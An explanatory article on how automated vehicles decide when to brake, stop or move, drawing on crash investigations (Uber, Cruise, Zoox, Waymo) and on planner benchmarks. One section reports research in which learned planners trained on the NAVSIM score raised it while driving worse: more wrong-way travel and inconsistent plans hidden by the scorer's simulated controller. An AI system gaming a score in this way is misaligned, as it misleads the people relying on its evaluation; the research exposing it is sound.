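The formula assumes that braking always prevents the collision and that the planner knows p. If braking works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 0.0002. The bigger problem is that the planner doesn't know p, because learned predictors are too coarse to estimate risks this small. Engineers can use indirect tests instead, such as requiring the danger to persist over several sensor readings before the car brakes.

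*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tests a system of this kind in simulation. When other road users crossed the car's path, the system braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions, missing 24 per cent. It braked unnecessarily in 799 of 71,497 harmless crossings, or 1.1 per cent. When the car was following a braking vehicle, the system missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions, all of them low-speed approaches to a vehicle that had stopped.

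How readily the system should brake for crossing traffic depends on how many crossings are harmless. The simulation had only about two harmless crossings for every avoidable collision. At that ratio, if a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the system seems to brake far too rarely, because braking in all 71,497 harmless trials would have done less harm than missing eight collisions. If a real car met a million harmless crossings for every avoidable collision, the same system would make about 11,000 unnecessary stops for every 0.76 collisions it prevented. With the same weighting, it would then do more harm than good.

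### Phantom braking

Phantom braking is sudden braking for no visible reason. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes reports that about 25,900 of the 695,000 Teslas under investigation slowed unexpectedly while driver assistance was on. Typically, the car lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within three seconds on a fast road, often in sunshine with shadows on the road surface. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the investigation in June 2026 after complaints had almost stopped, but it did not rule out a defect. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, which nobody can do in an empty robotaxi.

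Reports about heavy lorries are more serious. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) counts 347 reports of possible false activations in Daimler trucks. Of these, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Daimler told the regulator that the vast majority of false activations are very short and reduce speed by 5 mph. The reports are allegations, so they don't establish that false braking caused every crash.

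Needless braking has also injured people around driverless cars. In *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), NHTSA examined 7,632 hard-braking events involving cars from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. It determined that the cars had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The events include justified braking, so the figures don't give a crash rate for false alarms. In its recall, Cruise named wrong predictions about vehicles following close behind as one cause.

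Unnecessary hard braking by cars from Zoox, Amazon's driverless-car company, contributed to four collisions, according to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025). All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. Zoox described two of them to the regulator. In Las Vegas, a test car braked too hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating to overtake hit it from behind. In San Francisco four days later, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind a car. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcyclist hit the car.

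The two crashes seem to have had different causes. Zoox wrote in its recall that the software in the Las Vegas crash "may have reacted over-cautiously", which suggests that the threshold was too low or that the car braked too hard once the threshold was crossed. In San Francisco the forecast was wrong. Raising the threshold prevents some false alarms of either kind but causes more missed hazards, while a better forecast can reduce both false alarms and missed hazards. Zoox argued that neither problem was a safety defect, because such situations were rare and the severity was low. It filed the recall in light of NHTSA's position, after it had updated the software.

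### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber's engineers dealt with false alarms by delaying the car's response. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the company's test cars, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself along a road in Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph (72 km/h). It struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

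| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Classified as | Forecast or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 72 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Standing still or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Standing still |
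| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; planner steers around it |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's path; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds and gradual slowing begins |
| 0.02 | 63 | – | Operator turns the wheel |

The software used an object's earlier positions to forecast its path, but discarded them whenever it reclassified the object. Each time it reclassified the woman, it forecast that she would stand still or gave her a typical goal for that kind of object, such as following the lane. It gave no goal to unknown objects or to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could use measured speed to forecast the path of a pedestrian crossing elsewhere, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

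When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it began what Uber called action suppression. For one second, or until the operator took over, it held back the brakes while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it had introduced this delay because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The car did not warn the operator when the delay began.

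Uber's one-second delay applied in emergencies, which Uber defined as situations that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³ to avoid a collision. If the danger remained after the delay, the car would brake up to those limits, but only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, without braking hard to reduce the speed of impact.

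Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when suppression began. The table gives rough estimates of the impact speed if the car had braked at that moment instead, with no delay in the brakes. Police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 63 km/h |
| Within both of Uber's limits | 56 km/h |
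| At 7 m/s², without the jerk limit | 28 km/h |
| At 9 m/s², without the jerk limit | Stops just short of her |

The jerk limit mattered more than the braking limit. At 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s² of braking, but it had only 1.2 seconds left. The comfort-oriented cruise-control standard also caps jerk at 5 m/s³.

### Separating the causes

Perception was partly at fault, because the sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but the software didn't classify her consistently. This uncertainty led to a serious prediction error. A simple constant-velocity forecast that kept her earlier positions would probably have shown her walking into the car's path. Even with both of Uber's limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, and it was still roughly 47 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact. The limits alone would therefore not have made the crash inevitable if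 the forecast had been correct by then.

The driving objective was at fault for how the car responded in the last 1.2 seconds before impact. By then the software had correctly placed the pedestrian in the car's path, so a better forecast would not have changed what it did. The braking rule depended only on whether a collision could be avoided, and gave no value to reducing the speed of impact. Uber later changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a crash, and to keep an object's history when the object's classification changes.

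The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and back up about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

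Relying on an operator also changes the braking threshold. If she catches 99 of every 100 hazards that the software misses, a miss by the software does a hundredth as much harm on average, and the threshold rises from 0.0001 to about 0.01. Delaying the brakes to avoid false alarms then looks reasonable. But if she looks away 34 per cent of the time and misses the hazards that arise then, the threshold should be only about 0.0003. Uber could have used its in-car cameras to find out how often she looked away, but the investigators found that it rarely checked them.

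Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing the car would have given her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h). Volvo produced these results itself and assumed perfect sensors, but they suggest that braking even that late would have helped.

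The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also cited Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators, and failure to address automation complacency (the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works) as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

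Naming the operator first makes sense for a test car whose design depended on her, but it is much less useful to an engineer designing a car without an operator. The NTSB's separate findings are more relevant here, including the finding that withholding hard braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk.

### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car has nobody to take over when it can't or shouldn't continue, so its designers specify a state for it to reach, called the minimal risk condition. This is usually a stop at the roadside or in the lane. The manoeuvre that takes the car there is called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

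A "minimal risk condition" doesn't have to carry the lowest available risk. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the engineering body SAE International defines it as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a car that stops without analysing its surroundings isn't performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, and that even a proper one doesn't guarantee an acceptable risk.

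The objective "reach a stable stop out of the way" is a proxy. It works for a car with a failing sensor on a quiet street, but it can be disastrous if the car has just run someone over.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After their light turned green, a pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed what followed from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

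The pedestrian crossed the robotaxi's lane in 2.6 seconds. During that time the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph (9 to 22 km/h) because it predicted that she would be out of its lane by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, so the fault was in the objective, which let the car use up its safety margin. California requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and slow down or do whatever else is necessary for the pedestrian's safety. Koopman considers the acceleration a potential violation.

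Oncoming traffic then forced the woman to stop in the Nissan's lane. The robotaxi's forecasts for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but its software didn't account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The robotaxi kept going at about 18 mph (29 km/h) and lost track of her.

The pedestrian entered the car's lane about 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before impact. According to Exponent's analysis, the car would have avoided hitting her if it had braked at that moment. It sent its first braking command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). By then the software had stopped classifying her as a pedestrian and was braking for an unidentified obstacle that it treated as a possible person.

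The car's left front wheel ran over the woman, and 1.78 seconds after the impact the car stopped with her underneath. The collision software wrongly registered a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car began to pull over to reach its minimal risk condition. It dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). One wheel spun against her body, and the software classified this as a fault in the car's movement and brought the car to a gradual halt. Without this unintended stop, the car might have driven up to 100 feet (30 metres).

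Quinn Emanuel's report stresses that the accident would not have happened if the Nissan hadn't hit the pedestrian first, and presents the pullover as a safety measure that failed because the car did not detect her. Koopman accepts that the Nissan's driver behaved badly, but considers this account incomplete. He argues that other people's mistakes are predictable in general, even if each one is unusual, and that a driverless car has to respond to them sensibly. He would not let the car move after a collision until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who might be under the car.

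Exponent's analysis supports Koopman on the car's decision to move. Exponent acknowledges that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman's account is limited because he worked from Cruise's reports and could not check the redacted parts.

Better sensing under the car would have helped, but the car's priorities were also in the wrong order. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving. A rule to stay put after any unexplained impact until a human had looked would have blocked traffic for only a few seconds. That rule would not have depended on the software identifying the impact correctly, which the software failed to do.

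Cruise did not mention the dragging in its early reports to federal regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and the company recalled 950 vehicles. Koopman thinks Cruise's handling of this information, more than the crash itself, forced it to shut down its service.

### Stopped cars in the way

Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move off quickly. The criticism had a real basis, because a stopped car can obstruct traffic and emergency crews. In its Cruise investigation, NHTSA found that the danger of an immobilised car depends heavily on its location and visibility. None of the stoppages it reviewed led to a crash or an injury, but a count of crashes does not include any harm caused by delaying an ambulance.

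On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer, adding to the congestion.

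Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's public utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96 per cent of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Requests began to far exceed normal levels at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended the service about an hour later.

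The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it apparently counted each stop as a separate car. It also reported that people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

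The city also had trouble reaching Waymo. Dispatchers called its first-responder hotline 31 times and waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. In January, a Waymo representative had told the regulator that stalled cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The number was small, but the substation fire caused the whole outage.

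Each car's request for help was cautious and would have been harmless on an ordinary day, but the problem was that many cars sent requests at once. If remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and the cars send 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. A planner that assumes a ten-second wait will keep requesting help. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were also blocking each other, and warned that clearing such a jam may be difficult if the company treats each car as independent.

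Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as having a power cut, so cars there send fewer requests and cross junctions more decisively. This addresses the backlog but also removes a human check from some crossings when the streets are unusually disordered.

### Stopping, moving or asking for help

An example with invented penalties shows why no single choice is always safest. Blocking the road carries a penalty of 1 per second, and moving off and injuring someone carries a penalty of 1,000,000. Remote staff miss the danger 5 per cent of the time, while a crew can reach the car in 15 minutes and makes no mistakes.

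| Situation | Chance that moving injures someone | Wait for remote staff | Cost of moving at once | Cost of asking | Cost of waiting for a crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained impact | 1% | 10 s | 10,000 | **510** | 900 |
| Dark signal, ordinary evening | 0.01% | 10 s | 100 | **15** | 900 |
| Dark signal, city-wide power cut | 0.01% | 15 min | **100** | 905 | 900 |

The Cruise car moved at once in the first situation, and some Waymo cars kept sending requests in the third. If an ambulance is stuck behind the car, the penalty for each second is far more than 1, which makes waiting an even worse choice. A planner therefore needs current estimates of the queue, the danger ahead, and who is behind the car.

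The companies disclose little about how their cars make this choice. In 2026 the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven of them for *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Remote staff generally advise the car and don't steer it, although Tesla's can drive a car at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Several companies said their cars go to a minimal risk condition if they can't reach remote staff in time. All seven refused to disclose how often staff intervene, so outsiders can't estimate how large a surge in requests for help would overwhelm the staff.

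The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also criticises slow connections, with average one-way delays ranging from 100 milliseconds to at least 300 milliseconds. A car at 40 km/h travels 3.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, so the delay could matter while the car is moving. For a car that has already stopped at a dark signal, the delay is trivial compared with a queue of several minutes.

The companies also said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The senator's staff doubt this because a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. A car usually requests advice because its software is uncertain, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

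*Automated vehicles* (2026) examines how a car can leave a minimal risk condition. It maps the states the car could be in and the actions available to the car and its remote operator. In some cases the operator must choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk. The paper suggests keeping cars out of places where a minimal risk manoeuvre would end in such a position, even if they can drive there well. A robotaxi company might then have to avoid a long tunnel with no hard shoulder. Its passengers would have longer trips, but no remote operator would have to decide what to do with a car stranded halfway through.

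## How planners are scored and what the scores leave out

Developers first score a planner on recordings and in simulation, because they can't wait for a crash or a power cut to see how well it handles one. In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a trajectory for a recorded scene, and the score measures how far that trajectory is from the human driver's. The car never follows the plan, so a mistake has no consequences. In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car as the planner directs, so each decision affects the situation the planner has to handle next.

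### Open-loop and closed-loop scores in nuPlan

Dauner and colleagues compared the two kinds of test in 2023 on 1,118 nuPlan scenes of 15 seconds each. They ran the closed-loop test once with the other vehicles replaying their recorded movements and once with those vehicles following the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which let them brake for the car.

| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
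|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human path | – | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The planners that best predicted the human driver's path drove worst. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which requires no training, drove better than every learned planner. Cutting IDM's maximum acceleration from 1 to 0.1 m/s² raised its open-loop score, which measures how well it predicts the human's path, from 38 to 48, but lowered its score in reactive traffic from 77 to 54.

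The competition that nuPlan's developers held that year averaged the three scores. PDM-Closed would have averaged about 76. Dauner and colleagues therefore built PDM-Hybrid, which keeps the first two seconds of PDM-Closed's plan, the only part the controller uses, and lets a network adjust the rest. The car drives exactly as before, but the open-loop score doubles to 84 and the average rises to about 90. An early version of PDM-Hybrid beat 24 other teams to win the competition. Dauner and colleagues say that the network did not improve the driving, and they advise against using open-loop scores as the main measure of a planner.

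Closed-loop scores are also flawed, because simulated traffic doesn't behave like real traffic. According to Dauner and colleagues, replayed vehicles are too aggressive because they ignore the car being tested, while reactive ones stick to the centre of their lanes and are too passive. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, adds that IDM may have an unfair advantage when the traffic around it follows a similar model. PDM-Closed is built on IDM and might benefit too. It also outscored the recorded human path in reactive traffic, but this is weak evidence that it drives better than a person, because the human was responding to real drivers, who moved differently from the simulated ones.

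Learned planners have improved since 2023, so the ranking is out of date, but the warning about open-loop tests still holds. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found no significant correlation across seven newer planners between distance from the recorded path and closed-loop driving performance.

### The NAVSIM score

Many researchers now use NAVSIM, a benchmark that falls between the two kinds of test. It draws on about 120 hours of nuPlan's recordings. The planner receives sensor data and proposes one four-second trajectory. A simulated controller then follows that trajectory while all other road users move as they did in the recording. *S2Planner* (2026) points out that the planner cannot revise its plan.

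*SimWAM* (2026) writes out the current score, the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score:

EPDMS = NC · DAC · DDC · TLC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

Each term lies between 0 and 1. The first four multiply the total, so if any of them is zero, the total is zero. The table combines the definitions in *FPD-Drive* (2026), *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) and other papers.

| Term | What it measures |
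|---|---|
| NC | No collision that is the car's fault (0.5 for hitting a stationary object) |
| DAC | Staying on the road |
| DDC | Driving in the right direction: 1 for less than 2 metres the wrong way, 0.5 for 2 to 6 metres, 0 beyond that |
| TLC | Obeying traffic lights |
| EP | Progress compared with PDM-Closed |
| TTC | Keeping the time to collision above a threshold |
| LK | Keeping close to the lane centre, except at junctions |
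| HC | Keeping acceleration and jerk within comfort limits, given the car's recent motion |
| EC | Little change in acceleration and jerk between successive plans |

Suppose a recording shows a woman waiting at a crosswalk, and she stays on the kerb because the human driver doesn't stop. The planner PDM-Closed would cover 40 metres in four seconds. The scores below assume full marks for every term not mentioned.

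| Plan | Changed term | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Drive past her | – | 1.00 |
| Slow down to let her cross, covering 20 metres | EP = 0.5 | 0.84 |
| Drive past with too short a time to collision | TTC = 0 | 0.69 |
| Drive past, with 3 metres in the oncoming lane | DDC = 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Hit her | NC = 0 | 0 |

The plan that slows for the woman at the crosswalk loses 16 points out of 100 because the simulation replays her recorded movements. She stays on the kerb whatever the car does, so yielding looks like wasted time. She can't respond to the slowing car by hesitating, stepping back or starting to cross. A planner trained on such scores could learn that people at crosswalks always wait for it.

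NAVSIM's second version adds a two-stage test on difficult scenes. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) gives the formula:

total = S₁ · Σ wⱼ S₂ⱼ

S₁ is the score in the original scene. Each S₂ⱼ is the score in a synthetic follow-up scene, and the weights wⱼ depend on proximity. If the yielding plan scores 0.84 and then 0.9 and 0.4 in two follow-up scenes with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, its total is 0.84 × (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4) ≈ 0.65. According to *SimWAM*, traffic reacts to the car in the second stage. Adding follow-up scenes tests recovery from small errors much better than scoring a single plan, but the test still isn't a continuous drive.

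The second version also excuses a planner from a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in the recording. *DriveVLA-M0* explains that this avoids false penalties, for example when crossing a line was the only way past an obstacle. But it would also excuse a planner for running a red light if the recorded driver ran it too.

### Does a high score predict good driving?

Wang and colleagues at Bosch compared published results for eight planners on NAVSIM's first version and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes. The two rankings agreed well, with a correlation of 0.90. Distance from the recorded path is a much worse predictor of closed-loop rankings, but eight planners is a small sample, and the results came from different papers.

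The exception was a planner called SafeDrive, which had the best collision score of the eight and ranked third on NAVSIM but only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to its caution, since Bench2Drive can penalise slow driving. This explanation is doubtful because SafeDrive had the third-highest progress score, and two planners that made less progress beat it on Bench2Drive. The version of Bench2Drive used for the comparison also reports slow driving separately from the driving score.

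Progress predicted the Bench2Drive ranking better than collision avoidance did, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.45. This doesn't show that collisions matter less, because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding them, which left little difference to detect. Bench2Drive's driving score is itself a proxy. It multiplies the result by 0.5 when the car hits a pedestrian and by 0.7 when it runs a red light, so running two red lights lowers the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian.

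### Planners tuned to the score

Developers increasingly train planners on the same formula used to rank them. *FlowR2A* (2026), for example, uses the NAVSIM score both to build its training reward and to evaluate the trained planner. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examined how such training affects driving.

NAVSIM's first version gave no weight to driving direction. In a test of 42 pairs of plans that matched on every scored property, one plan in each pair drove an average of 8.8 metres on the wrong side of the road, yet the paired plans scored practically the same. Compliance with driving direction also fell in trained planners. Reinforcement learning raised the score of one planner, ReCogDrive-2B, from 0.863 to 0.905, while its compliance fell from 0.980 to 0.967 and the changes of heading in its plans more than tripled.

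The comfort term was almost useless for telling planners apart, because only 0.14 per cent of plans failed it. Few plans failed partly because NAVSIM scores the car's motion after the simulated controller has smoothed it. ReCogDrive-2B's planned peak acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s² during training, while the scored acceleration rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

Zhu and colleagues then ran planners in closed loop on 288 difficult scenes, with and without this smoothing. Without it, the car moved exactly as planned.

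| Planner | With controller: before → after training | Exact playback: before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.58 → 0.80 | 0.69 → 0.45 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.70 → 0.83 | 0.79 → 0.40 |
| NoRD | 0.46 → 0.65 | 0.52 → 0.67 |

Under exact playback, Qwen-Drive left the road in 111 scenes after training, up from 26 before. It repeatedly planned to slow down, then replaced that plan with a faster one half a second later. The left-hand results are closer to real driving because they use a simulated controller, and a real car also has a controller. But no real controller exactly matches the simulated one, and the gain from training depends so heavily on the simulated controller that it may not carry over to a real car.

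Tuning to the score doesn't always do harm. NoRD improved under both conditions, and its plans became smoother and went in the right direction more often. It started from a much lower score, so it could gain by fixing real faults. Adding terms to the score also helps. On NAVSIM's newer two-stage test, training no longer gave ReCogDrive-2B any advantage (0.278 before, 0.270 after), largely because its successive plans had become so inconsistent.

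### Waymo's crash rates

A simulated score can't show how many people a planner injures. Waymo has the most road data, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It counts its crashes, whoever was at fault, and compares them with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death.

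| Injury crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The intervals in the table come from a simple Poisson calculation on Waymo's rounded counts. They treat the human rate as exact, so the true uncertainty is greater. Even so, chance can't plausibly explain reductions this large. The reductions are also consistent with an earlier peer-reviewed Waymo study of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). Waymo's summary of that study gives reductions of 92 per cent for pedestrians and 82 per cent for cyclists.

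The human crash rate needs more scrutiny than Waymo's crash counts. It comes from police reports and mileage estimates for roads other than motorways, and Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. People don't report every crash, so Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes are missing from police records. If none were missing, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would fall from 93 to 63. The estimated benefit would then be smaller, but Waymo's seven crashes would still be 89 per cent fewer than expected.

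The average human driver is also a low standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for unimpaired drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But it has compared its cars with newer human-driven ones, in a study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over the study's 25.3 million miles, Waymo's bodily-injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for all human-driven cars and 90 per cent lower than for the latest models. Modern safety equipment therefore explains very little of the difference.

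Professional drivers would be a fairer comparison for a taxi service. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) used human Uber drivers in San Francisco as its benchmark, but Waymo had then reported only about a million driverless miles to the state regulator. Waymo says that no public data on taxi or ride-hailing drivers covers a wide enough range of crashes to repeat the comparison now.

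Quartz (2026) reported analysts' concerns that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, and that the worst crashes are rare. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically reliable result on deaths. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who analysed the data and strongly supports the technology, still called for independent checks and wider reporting of crashes and miles, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025). Outsiders can already reproduce much of Waymo's analysis because the company publishes its mileage and the identification numbers of its crash reports.

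*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars. If one type of crash falls by more than the total, its share shrinks. In Waymo's latest figures, pedestrian crashes make up about 4 per cent of its injury crashes, compared with 9 per cent at the human rate. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48 per cent and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The totals don't separate out crashes where a human driver hit the Waymo, so they can't show how often its braking surprised the driver behind.

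The new data also bears on Waymo's more assertive driving. The reduction in serious-injury crashes was 91 per cent in mid-2025 and 95 per cent a year later, after some 170 million more miles. If the assertive style had made serious crashes much more common, the reduction should have shrunk. This is only indirect evidence, though, because the mix of cities changed over that period.

### What a low injury rate can't show

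These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers do. But a planner can treat people badly without injuring them. If Waymo's cars had startled someone in a crosswalk once every 10,000 miles (an invented rate), they would have startled about 27,000 people by June 2026 without changing any number in the table.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out some injuries. It counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, because police databases omit vehicles that nobody hit. A cyclist who swerves to avoid a Waymo and falls would therefore not be counted. This rule keeps the comparison fair, but it excludes a kind of harm that human-aware planning is supposed to prevent.

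Injury rates also don't count illegal driving unless somebody gets hurt. The illegal school-bus passes in Austin, for example, have no effect on the injury rate, even though each one endangers children who have learned to trust a bus's flashing lights.

### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) without a safety driver hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off.

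Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings from school and car cameras. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. A girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle ahead. The Waymo braked, struck her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the roadside, where it stayed until police arrived.

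Waymo said its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before hitting her. It also said its peer-reviewed model predicted that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h), as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026).

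NHTSA is looking at an earlier stage of the drive. The collision happened within two blocks of the school, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA said it would investigate whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given those conditions. It also planned to examine how the software is meant to behave around schools at drop-off time, whether it keeps to speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact.

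### How the human comparison model works

Waymo calls its reference driver NIEON, short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". Comparing a car with a reference driver means putting an imaginary driver in the car's place when the danger appears. The driver takes some time to react and then brakes, and the model calculates the speed at impact.

If the car and the human both brake at 7 m/s², a rough calculation shows that the human hits the child at 14 mph instead of 6 mph by starting to brake 0.3 seconds later. Software with sensors on all sides could quite plausibly react 0.3 seconds sooner than an attentive person, and at these speeds that is a real benefit to the child.

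But the comparison gives the human the same approach speed as the car. The next table changes only that speed. It assumes that the car starts braking after 0.5 seconds and the human after 0.8, and that the girl appears at the same distance each time. The delays are invented, and the distance is calculated from them and Waymo's 6 mph figure.

| Approach speed | Car's speed at impact | Attentive human's speed at impact |
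|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 9 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

In this example, a human driver passing the queue at 12 mph would have avoided the girl. The car reacted faster but was going 17 mph and hit her. A driver who expects children to run out between vehicles near a school slows down before seeing one. A comparison that starts when the child appears leaves out the decision to slow down, so it can't be used to answer NHTSA's question, even if its reaction times are accurate.

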